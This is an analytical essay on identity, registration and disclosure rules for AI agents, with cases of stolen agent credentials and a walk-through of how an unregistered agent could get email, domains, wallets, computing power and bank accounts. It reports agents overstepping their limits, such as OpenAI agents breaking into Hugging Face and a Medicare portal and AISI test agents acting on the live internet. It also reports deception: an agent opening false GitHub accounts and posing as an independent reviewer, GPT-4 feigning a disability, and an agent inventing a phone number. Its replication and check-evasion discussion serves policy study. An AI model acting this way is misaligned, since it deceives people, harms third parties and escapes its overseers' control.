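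Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. A provider can leave the notice out when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

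Whether an agent has to disclose that it is AI therefore depends on who it is dealing with. If the traveller's agent sends its booking to the airline's server, Article 50 doesn't require disclosure because no person is involved. If the same agent phones a hotel in Oslo to ask for a late check-in, the receptionist should find out that the caller is AI. An email to the airline's complaints department is harder to classify. The agent can't know whether a person or another AI system will read it, so a cautious provider would have it disclose either way.

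The duty would have applied to the test in which GPT-4 pretended to have a disability to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Anyone offering that system in the EU today would have to design it to make clear to the worker that it was AI. The worker might then refuse, or ask who wanted the CAPTCHA solved.

Article 50 would not oblige the agent to identify its operator or principal. Somebody who receives a notice learns only that the caller is AI, so a fraudster's agent could truthfully say "I am an AI assistant" at the start of every call and remain untraceable. The duty to disclose falls on the provider. A person who has built his own agent for fraud is unlikely to comply with a labelling rule, and the authorities cannot fine him if they don't know who he is.

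Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The agent's email to the hotel would need this mark where technically feasible. The requirement covers synthetic content, not actions such as clicks, payments or changes to account settings, so an agent could buy things online without producing anything that must be marked.

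The EU could close this gap by requiring agents to label their activity as well as their writing. The label might be an extra header on a web request, perhaps signed under Web Bot Auth. Honest providers could add it with little effort, but a site could learn nothing about a visitor from a missing label, just as it learns nothing from an unsigned request.

An advantage of disclosure over registration is that it creates no database of names and no new credential for criminals to steal. A person can also let her agent disclose that it is an AI without revealing to the government what the agent is doing.

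The AI Act also requires registration, but for a different purpose. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of most such systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must register themselves and the system in an EU database. An agent built for hiring could be covered. The database would then have one entry for the product, listing its provider and intended purpose, regardless of how many copies were running or who was using them. A general shopping agent would normally not be listed.

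The table compares the rules on registration. The first row describes a bill and the second a plan, so neither was binding in December 2026.

| Rules | Who must register | What the register records | Penalty for not registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: AI AGENT Act (bill) | Providers whose agents use a large platform's interface for agents | Not specified; the FTC would decide | The platform may refuse the agent, and the FTC could seek fines for each affected user |
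| China: digital plan for 2026 to 2030 | Nobody yet | Undecided; the plan calls for standards on agent identifiers | None yet |
| EU: Article 50 of the AI Act | Nobody | Nothing; some systems must disclose that they are AI | None; failing to disclose can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| EU: high-risk database under the AI Act | Providers of most high-risk systems, once the rules apply | The provider, the system and its purpose, but not each running agent | The same maximum fines as for Article 50 |

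## Stolen agent credentials and leaked registries: cases from 2025 and 2026

Unlike the EU's disclosure rule, most of the proposals give agents tokens, keys or certificates, and some also create a record of the people behind the agents. Thieves have already stolen credentials and records of these kinds. In 2025 and 2026, they used agents' credentials to get companies' customer records and a great deal of free computing, and the credentials made their activity look like somebody else's. The stolen credentials were bearer tokens and API keys, so the cases are better evidence about how companies protect today's credentials than about the newer signed schemes.

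### Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies connected Drift to their other systems, particularly Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift used OAuth tokens to access those systems, and Salesloft held the tokens for all of its customers.

Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025. According to the investigation summary on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they later reached Drift's cloud servers and took its customers' tokens. In Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce.

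The usual figure of 700 victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted". Google's own report gives no number. One victim, the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote of "hundreds" in its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), and said it lost mostly business contacts, sales account information and basic case data.

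The thieves searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which is why Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to collect credentials. These credentials probably end up in customer records when people paste them into requests for help.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. This prevented further thefts, but each company still had to find and replace the passwords and keys in its exported records. The thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Investigators confirmed this on 28 August, and Google revoked those tokens too.

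Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so it asked the customers to cancel them at each service. One victim, SpyCloud, was no longer a customer. Trend Micro, a security company, infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token when its contract ended.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, became popular in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held API tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations.

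Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. A thief could have taken over the network's best-known accounts, including one with a "karma" score above 500,000, and used their reputations to spread scams or hostile instructions to other agents. Wiz did not report any criminal doing this, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same weakness, so others may have too.

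Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the table of tokens 83 minutes later and the rest of the database by 01:00 the next day. Securing the database didn't cancel any tokens somebody had already copied. To do that, Moltbook would have had to replace all 1.5 million, and Wiz doesn't report whether it did.

The database also showed that only about 17,000 human owners were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no limit on how fast people could register agents, so one person with a short program could have registered a million. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as agents.

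The average doesn't show whether a few owners had most of the agents, and some people may have opened several owner accounts. Even so, the 17,000 owner accounts are a much better guide to how many people were involved than the 1.5 million agents. The ERC-8004 registries don't allow this comparison. Moltbook's owner records made the count possible, but they also contained owners' email addresses, which were exposed while the database was open.

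### Stolen keys that pay for computing

In March 2026, a thief stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault left the server open to the public for several days. The thief got the key from one of the agents and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) estimates that the thief used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given to METR for free.

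METR didn't notice sooner partly because its own tests use models heavily. It also wasn't paying for the credits, and the developer couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. After discovering the theft, METR replaced every credential on the server and cut off the researcher's access while it investigated. It found no sign that the thief had obtained anything beyond the key.

Criminals have since automated this sort of theft. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* summarises an Amazon report on a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Agents stole keys for AI services, checked that they worked and put them in a shared pool. They used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. People chose the agents' targets, and Amazon linked the campaign with moderate confidence to groups connected to China.

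Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports Google's finding that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. It adds that the legitimate account holder is billed and blamed for what the thief does. A stolen key would also hide an agent with no known principal, because the AI company's records would show a customer it had already accepted.

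### Companies that hold other people's tokens

Drift put its customers at risk because one company held the tokens for all of them. The same thing happened at least twice in 2026.

Context.ai made an AI office suite that could work in its users' other accounts. In March, it discovered an intruder in its systems. Its *Security Update*, published in April, says the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel wasn't a customer. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that hackers were asking $2 million for the stolen data.

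Composio connects agents to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack. On 21 May an intruder took the tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen others. Composio (2026) puts this at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The intruder probably also had access to 5,241 of the API keys that customers used to reach Composio. The company told customers to check their GitHub accounts for activity over about eight hours that day.

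The clean-up took days. Composio revoked the 5,241 keys and every connection it knew the intruder had taken, then deleted every customer API key created before late on 22 May. It warned that this would break the software of any customer who hadn't switched to a new key. It had no way to revoke some other connections, fewer than 5%. It asked more than 50 other companies to find and cancel exposed credentials on their side.

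Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) explains that the agent platform used Composio to connect to other services, and that the intruder took GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers. Some of those customers may never have heard of Composio.

### Discord's ID photos

Registries that check people's identities can also leak the documents used to prove them. Discord, a chat platform, asks some users to prove their age. In October 2025 it disclosed that someone had broken into 5CA, an outside company that handled its customer service, to extort a ransom from Discord. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder may have seen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, and could also have obtained names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

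SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. Discord's figure of 70,000 counts users, not photos, but that would explain the gap only if each user had sent nearly 30 photos. Both sides had reasons to skew their figures, since the hackers were demanding money and a low estimate suited Discord.

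Discord cut off 5CA's access to its support system, but nobody can revoke a photo that a thief has already copied. Users can't replace their faces, and replacing a passport may take weeks and cost money. Even then, a careless website may still accept the photo of the old one. Criminals could use such photos to register agents under other people's names. They are also getting better at passing live checks. According to the Amazon report that Cybernews summarises, attackers in a separate campaign used real-time deepfakes against the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

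Discord's vendor held the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. A registry of agents' principals would need appeals too, because its software would wrongly reject some honest people. They would then send more documents for a human to review, quite possibly at an outside company. Passports could leak this way even if the registry kept its main database very secure. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one of Discord's outside vendors had again come under scrutiny over its handling of users' information.

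A leak from an agent registry could reveal more than the Discord leak did, because the names combined with the links between pseudonyms would show which shops each person's agent had visited. The registry could reduce this risk by deleting documents once it has checked them and keeping the links on a separate system. It would still have to keep the names for as long as it needed to be able to trace anyone.

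### What would have reduced the harm

Three measures recur in the proposals: making agents sign their requests, giving them less authority, and making credentials expire sooner. The table gives a judgement on how each measure would have affected these cases.

| Case | Signed requests | Less authority | Shorter lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Yes, if the thieves couldn't also use the signing keys | Yes; a chat agent rarely needs to export a company's customer records | Only if the thieves couldn't renew the tokens |
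| Moltbook | Partly; reading a list of public keys is harmless, but an intruder could have replaced them | Little; the tokens already worked only on Moltbook | No, because the database would have shown each new token |
| METR | Yes, if the agent couldn't reveal the signing key | Yes; a spending limit would have helped most | Yes; the thief had three weeks |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Yes, on the same condition as for Drift | Yes; the employee had allowed everything | Only if the intruder couldn't renew the token |
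| Composio | Yes, on the same condition as for Drift | Partly; some agents do need to change code | Little, unless tokens expired within minutes or a few hours |
| Discord | No | Yes; the vendor could have seen only open appeals | Yes, in the sense of deleting photos sooner |

Another measure is to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. Okta, a Drift customer that sells identity software, had set this restriction in Salesforce, and it blocked the thieves when they tried to use one of Okta's tokens, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta adds that many online services don't offer this setting. It also wouldn't stop a thief who works from inside the victim's own systems, as Biometric Update reports of an attacker Google studied.

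Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a signing key, could have avoided the central problem. He has a commercial interest, since Okta's products support it, but the claim is reasonable if Drift had kept its keys out of the thieves' reach. The thieves were already inside Drift's cloud servers, so they could have copied any keys stored in files next to the tokens. A separate device that signs requests without releasing the key would have prevented this. The thieves might still have got the device to sign requests for them, but only while they stayed on Drift's servers, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them.

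Short credential lifetimes protect less against theft of data than against theft of money or computing. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers' agents that search GitHub for the secrets applications use to log in. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that one such agent was taking data five minutes after it began searching. A credential that lasted an hour would have given it plenty of time to take data.

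Revocation is often slow even after the victim notices the theft. Under the sample settings in the Web Bot Auth draft, a key can keep working for up to a day after an operator removes it from its directory. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026) warns that some OAuth tokens also survive a change of password, so a user who changes her password after a theft may wrongly believe she has locked the thief out.

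### How much a thief could spend

Suppose Maria's agent pays with a card that has a limit of $1,000 a day, and her bank account can cover that spending. In one version, the agent has a bearer token that gives full access for 90 days. In the other, it has a credential that lasts one hour, allows $100 of spending and works only with a matching signing key. In both cases, a thief steals the credential as soon as it is issued.

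A thief with the 90-day token can spend up to 90 × $1,000 = $90,000. With the one-hour credential, he can spend nothing if he has copied only the credential, and $100 if he also has the key.

| What happens | 90-day token, full access | One-hour credential, $100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The thief copies the token or credential, but no key | $90,000 | $0 |
| He copies everything the agent uses to pay, once | $90,000 | $100 |
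| The same, but Maria cancels after ten days | $10,000 | $100 |
| He controls the agent's server for 90 days, and it gets a new credential every hour | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The last row shows why short lifetimes alone are not enough. A new $100 credential every hour allows $2,400 a day, which is more than the card's $1,000 daily limit, so the thief can still spend $1,000 a day, as he could with the token. To prevent this, the bank or card network has to add up what the agent spends across all its credentials and limit the total. If the limit were $100 in any 30 days, the thief could take about $300 over the 90 days.

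The thief in METR's case used $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or roughly $1,190 an hour, so a $100 limit would have run out in about five minutes. But METR's own tests would have reached that limit almost as quickly. METR would have needed a much higher limit, and a thief could have spent up to that too. Small limits suit people like Maria better than organisations with large and irregular bills.

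These sums leave out stolen data, which a spending limit doesn't protect. If the one-hour credential also let the agent read all of Maria's email, a thief could copy years of messages within the hour and search them for passwords, as the Drift thieves did with customer records. The credential would have to limit what the agent can read as tightly as what it can spend.

### Do agent credentials replace something worse?

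Supporters of agent credentials can reply that agents already have credentials worth stealing. According to NIST, people commonly share their own logins with agents. Some of Moltbook's private messages contained OpenAI API keys that users had shared through their agents, and METR's agent had access to a key with no spending limit. A thief who gets Maria's password can read everything in her account and may be able to lock her out of it. If her agent instead had a credential that could only be used to buy up to $100 of books, its theft would do far less harm, and she could cancel it without changing her password.

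This is a good argument for narrow credentials, but it depends on the agent no longer holding the password. Many websites don't support delegation, so Maria's agent may keep her passwords for those sites and receive new credentials for the others. A thief who breaks into the agent then gets both. She is still better off at the sites that accept the new credentials, if the agent hasn't also kept her old passwords for them.

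The credentials also have to limit access narrowly in practice. Drift's customers used OAuth, so they avoided exposing their passwords directly, and Salesloft could cancel all their tokens together. But thieves still used the tokens to export large amounts of data. The Vercel employee who chose "Allow All" had also delegated access instead of handing over a password. As Cybernetica warned about Estonia, a powerful but weakly protected credential makes the agent the easier target.

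Storing many credentials together can cancel out part of the benefit of limiting each one. If each of the 5,001 GitHub connections taken from Composio had been a $100 spending credential, the thief could have spent up to $500,100. Each victim would have lost at most $100, and some might not have complained. Tying each credential to a key on the user's device would make this harder, because the thief would have to break into thousands of devices. It would also make agents less convenient, since many run on a company's servers while the user's laptop is closed.

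Some of the proposed credentials, such as the signing keys in Web Bot Auth and Visa's scheme, give thieves something new to steal without replacing a password. Registries of principals are also new targets. An agent that logs in with Maria's password doesn't require anyone to collect a copy of her passport, so the argument that the new credentials replace worse ones can't justify the risk of that copy leaking.

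## How far an unregistered agent could get in acquiring accounts, money and computing power

The thefts in the last section began with access that a person or company had set up, but an agent with no principal might have to start with nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such an agent could arise if an organisation believes it has shut an agent down but copies keep running, obtain computing power and evade attempts to stop them.

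Suppose one of these copies is running on a forgotten server. It has no money, accounts or registered principal. Six things would help it keep running and grow: an email account, a web domain, a cryptocurrency wallet, paid work, rented computing power and a bank account. Companies and countries differ in what they check, so this section describes common practice. At any step, the agent might also steal a credential or pay someone to lend their name.

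### Email, a domain and a wallet

Large email providers commonly require new users to solve a CAPTCHA and enter a code from a text message, but smaller ones may require neither. These checks are mainly meant to stop bulk sign-ups, and the code shows only that somebody controls a phone number. None of the main proposals would add an agent check at sign-up, and an agent could avoid one by filling in the form as a person would. A personhood credential would work better here because every applicant would have to show one, but providers would then be asking billions of people to prove they are human.

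Companies that sell web domains collect a name, a postal address, an email address and a phone number. Their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, require them to confirm that the email address or phone number works. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also requires them to have procedures for verifying the details. Some national registries check identity documents, but many sellers don't. Web Bot Auth would make a domain more useful to the agent, which could sign its requests and build up a good record under that domain, but it wouldn't add a check on the buyer.

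A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a pair of keys that software can generate without contacting any company, so an agent can create one without showing identification or posing as a human. Identity checks usually come later, when someone swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money at an exchange that has to identify its customers. MetaComp's extension of the Travel Rule would add names to transfers that go through financial firms, but not to transfers made directly between two private wallets.

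*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that the ability to acquire cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources", because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. But the agent's wallet is empty, so it needs an income before it can buy anything.

### Paid work

Freelance marketplaces usually pay through a bank or a payment company, and many check a worker's identity before paying out, so an unregistered agent might do the work and be unable to collect the money. A marketplace that doesn't check identity sees only a profile, messages and the finished work, all of which software can produce. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that crowdwork platforms ask for agent IDs, but they were concerned with agents that hire people. An agent looking for work could apply as a person and give no agent ID.

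Selling software raises the same problem. In a test described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it appeared in the App Store. Unlike the agent in the hypothetical case, this one had credentials for a developer account, supplied by the researchers, so Apple had an existing customer to hold responsible.

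In that test, Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers for one. They think their instructions may have encouraged it to avoid asking for help. Apple accepted the app anyway, so a required field is a weak check unless someone verifies the answer.

An unregistered agent could also sell to other agents. In April 2026, Agent.market, a marketplace for automated programs, reported totals of 69,000 bots, 165 million transactions and $50 million in volume (cited in *Trust Without Trusting*, 2026). That is about 30 cents a transaction and $725 a bot. The figures don't show what a typical bot earned, because volume isn't profit and the same dollar can change hands many times. But they do suggest that an agent selling to other agents would be paid in very small amounts, which few buyers would think worth an identity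 check.

### Computing power

If the agent's model is available only through the company that made the model or a reseller, the agent needs an account with one of them, and the company can cut the agent off. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are openly available, the agent only needs to rent a machine with suitable chips.

Large cloud companies typically ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and may look more closely at a customer who wants many AI chips. They don't usually ask for a passport, so they rely largely on the identity check done by the bank that issued the card.

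In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The rule concerned foreign access to American computing, and providers would first have had to work out which customers were foreign, but it did not require them to check whether a customer was a person or software.

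Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for renting AI chips, but these would be up to each provider. A provider that asked only agents for ID would miss any agent that signed up through the ordinary website.

The agent may also find a seller that doesn't require a bank card. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reports that some AI model access services and some emerging cloud services accept cryptocurrency. It considers this important because agents have no natural person's identity to show a bank. An agent that can earn and spend cryptocurrency might not need a bank at all. How far it got would then depend on how much computing power these sellers could supply and how many of them identify their customers in some other way.

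An agent can also get computing power without buying it. The thief who stole METR's key used $600,000 of somebody else's model credits. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code in a space rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Modal's customer checks couldn't have stopped the agents, because they never became customers.

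### A bank account

The bank account is the hardest of the six to get. An agent can't pass a bank's KYC checks just by posing as a human, because the bank requires a specific person with matching identity documents. An agent ID wouldn't add much when the account is opened, since the bank would have to check the principal named in it anyway. It could help later by showing which payments an agent had made.

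An agent isn't currently a legal person, so it can't hold an account in its own name. Two proposals could partly change this. Hadfield and colleagues report that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a form of company that humans would own and only agents would run, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. A bank would presumably ask such a company for its human owners, as it does with other companies. An agent with no principal would therefore gain little from either proposal, unless the register of owners contained false names.

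### How agents have done at identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well models can perform several of these steps. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tasks related to self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to new machines and keep running. The tasks include passing know-your-customer checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

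According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tasks, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. The tasks are simplified, though, and a real agent would have to do many of them in a row without anyone noticing. At the time, AISI considered real-world success unlikely.

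*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey from August 2025, listed identity checks, lasting deployments and realistic security among the remaining gaps. It suggested that models could overcome these barriers within a few generations.

Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from accidents and from tests of other skills. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models on simulated computer networks. The models had access to the real internet and ran without the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

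The agents had little trouble opening some kinds of account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six internet-service providers and got past four CAPTCHAs. Mythos 5 opened several accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub under false identities. These counts don't include the number of attempts, so they don't give a success rate, and none of the accounts was with a bank. Still, the results make it hard to rely on CAPTCHAs to keep agents out.

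The later steps of replication also look easier than they did in 2025. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an evaluation by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a small network in four out of five trials. The testers had made each machine trivial to break into, so the evaluation tested the model's ability to copy itself rather than its ability to hack. An agent that can copy itself like this has no central point where anyone can shut it down.

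The results suggest that the hypothetical agent could probably get an email account, a domain and a wallet. To get paid work or rent computing power, it would need to find sellers with weak checks. None of the results shows an agent opening a real bank account by itself.

### The cheapest route

If the agent can do without a bank, we can't infer much about how hard its whole task is from the strength of the bank's check. Suppose it wants to rent one server and can get an account in three ways. The table gives the cost of getting past the seller's checks in each case, excluding rent. All the figures are invented.

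| Route | Today | Large cloud company adds a check | Small host adds one too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | $50 | $500 | $500 |
| Small host that takes cryptocurrency | $80 | $80 | $600 |
| Person who lends a name | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| **Cheapest route** | **$50** | **$80** | **$200** |

The large company's new check adds $450 to the cost of getting an account there, but the agent's cost rises by only $30 because it goes to the small host instead. When the small host adds a check as well, the agent's cost reaches $200. After that, even perfect checks at both companies would not raise the cost further unless borrowing a name became harder, because the agent could borrow a name instead.

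An agent's minimum cost is the sum of the lowest prices at which it can get each thing it needs. If it needs a server and an email account, and the cheapest ways to get them cost $80 and $5, the minimum is $85. Making bank accounts ten times harder to open doesn't change that total unless one of those ways requires a bank account.

An imperfect check can still be useful. If each attempt costs $5 and one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent will pay $50 on average for an account. Failed attempts may also expose the agent, especially if companies warn each other about them.

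The cost per copy of an agent also depends on how many copies share a lent name. If one name costs $200 and supports a thousand copies, each copy costs 20 cents. With a limit of ten copies per name, the same thousand copies would need a hundred names, which would cost $20,000, or $20 a copy. A limit on identities per person could therefore raise the cost more than stricter passport checks would.

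Customer checks by large providers on big orders of AI chips could still limit how large an anonymous agent's operations became, even if they did nothing to stop it from surviving on a small scale. Small hosts may not have many suitable chips. If they have only 100 available between them, an agent that needs eight can rent them there, but one that needs 5,000 has to use a large provider.

### Payment limits and cryptocurrency

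Hadfield and colleagues think that existing payment protocols for agents mostly standardise transactions and don't address an agent accumulating wealth. They suggest compliance checks before an agent may transact, limits on the kinds of transaction, and procedures for freezing accounts known to belong to rogue agents. A bank could apply all three to an agent that uses a known customer's account. Freezing is probably the most useful of the three against an agent with no principal, because it works even if the name on the account is false.

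They also see that limits could backfire by pushing agents towards less regulated systems, most obviously cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency has no significant barrier to entry, no built-in identity check and little oversight, and nobody can reverse a payment, so stricter banks would make it relatively more attractive.

Since checking every customer in the economy would be a heavy burden, Hadfield and colleagues would start with the models. AI companies could train them to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to. Unlike an ID scheme, this doesn't depend on the seller to check the customer. An agent that had drifted away from its task might still refuse.

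It would do much less against someone who wants the agent to misbehave. AISI finds that basic techniques can cheaply remove a trained refusal from a model with openly available weights, the kind of model an agent could most easily run without a company's permission. A fraudster could also give the explicit instruction. Agents that nobody has tampered with may also deceive people. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 did so in pursuit of its task, although no one had told it to.

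### Hugging Face: nine days to find the operator

Three incidents in 2026 show how investigators currently trace agents. In the largest, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They had found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet, including 14 in one dataset, and then ran code on 41 of the company's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was responsible.

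OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about other activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it.

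An agent ID wouldn't have prevented the attack. The agents used real people's credentials, so they would have looked to Hugging Face like its own users. If OpenAI had set up its research systems to sign every outgoing request, these requests would probably still have been unsigned, because the agents left by a route that OpenAI hadn't meant to open.

An ID might have shortened the search by a week at most, since the attack ended on 13 July and the companies made the connection on the 20th. The server's name was in effect an accidental identifier. A public register linking it to a security contact at OpenAI could have helped Hugging Face call the right company as soon as it found the name, if the owner wasn't already obvious. Tying the users' credentials to signing keys would have helped more, because the exposed credentials would not have worked without the keys.

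### Medicare: 83 days to tell the victim

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government gave to parliament:

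| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach only because it searched its past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, and the government said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared normal.

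The portal's weakness let the agent in without an account or password, so it never reached a point where anyone might have asked for an ID. If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests anyway, Services Australia could have identified the operator in June, but only if it had noticed the intrusion. The published timeline gives no sign that it did before the email.

Most of the delay happened after the agent acted and had nothing to do with anonymity. OpenAI knew whose agent it was for at least 29 days before it told the agency. It then wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security concludes that organisations need to monitor their agents while they run. A reporting deadline would also have helped more than an ID.

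### AISI: an agent with false names

The most serious of AISI's 19 cases also comes closest to showing an agent trying to stay anonymous. A Mythos 5 agent wrongly decided that a public software project was part of its task and tried to get malicious code into it. It opened a GitHub account to propose the change. When another user warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the first. The project's maintainer refused the code.

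AISI caught the agent on 28 July, when its own monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, and it can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had switched off the filters and left internet access open. Those conditions help explain the attacks, but GitHub's checks on new accounts were its usual ones.

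An agent that invents names wouldn't volunteer its real ID, but a compulsory check could have made a difference here. If GitHub had required a personhood credential for each account, the agent couldn't have opened even one without a human's help. If AISI had lent it a credential, both accounts would have been linked to the same anonymous human, and GitHub could have seen that the "independent" reviewer wasn't independent. However, every programmer on GitHub would need a credential too.

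An ID attached to a shared account would still not show which agent had used it. Another Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login in a public place, and later agents found and used it. An ID on that account would have led to AISI, but not to the agent that misused the account.

All three incidents had an operator to find, and the operator's own records settled the question. Nobody has had to trace an agent that has no operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the actions of a runaway copy can still be attributed to the organisation that first deployed it. But that organisation may have deleted its logs by then, or published the model for anyone to run. The paper places this kind of replication "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address".

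### If most honest agents carried IDs

Adler and colleagues argue that services will grow suspicious of agents without credentials. This is also the best argument for IDs, and it gets much stronger as more honest agents carry them. Suppose 10,000 agents a month ask a cloud company for an account, and ten of them have no principal and will never register. If 20% of the honest agents carry IDs, a company that refuses the rest turns away 7,992 honest customers to keep out ten bad ones. If 99% carry IDs, it turns away about 100, a loss it could easily bear.

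*Law at the Speed of AI* extends this to the whole economy. As more companies refuse unregistered agents, those agents can obtain fewer resources. This partly addresses the problem of agents taking the easiest route, since the easy routes close one by one. The paper's scheme would also bind credentials to devices, so a replicating agent that took over a registered machine couldn't use the machine's credential elsewhere. The scheme wouldn't stop the agent from breaking into the machine.

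The paper argues for making registration a condition of deployment from the outset. If governments wait until agents are everywhere, many unregistered ones will already exist, and any that copy themselves will add to the number. An agent that registers late also has no record of who authorised its earlier actions. This is a reasonable case for starting early, but it depends on someone being able to enforce registration on people who run openly available models on their own computers.

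Even if 99% of honest agents had IDs, the ten agents could still apply through the website as human customers. The argument works best where a seller can ask every customer for identification, human or not. Email providers and bookshops would lose too much business if they did this. A company that rents out thousands of AI chips at a time has fewer customers and larger orders, so it could check the person or company behind each order.
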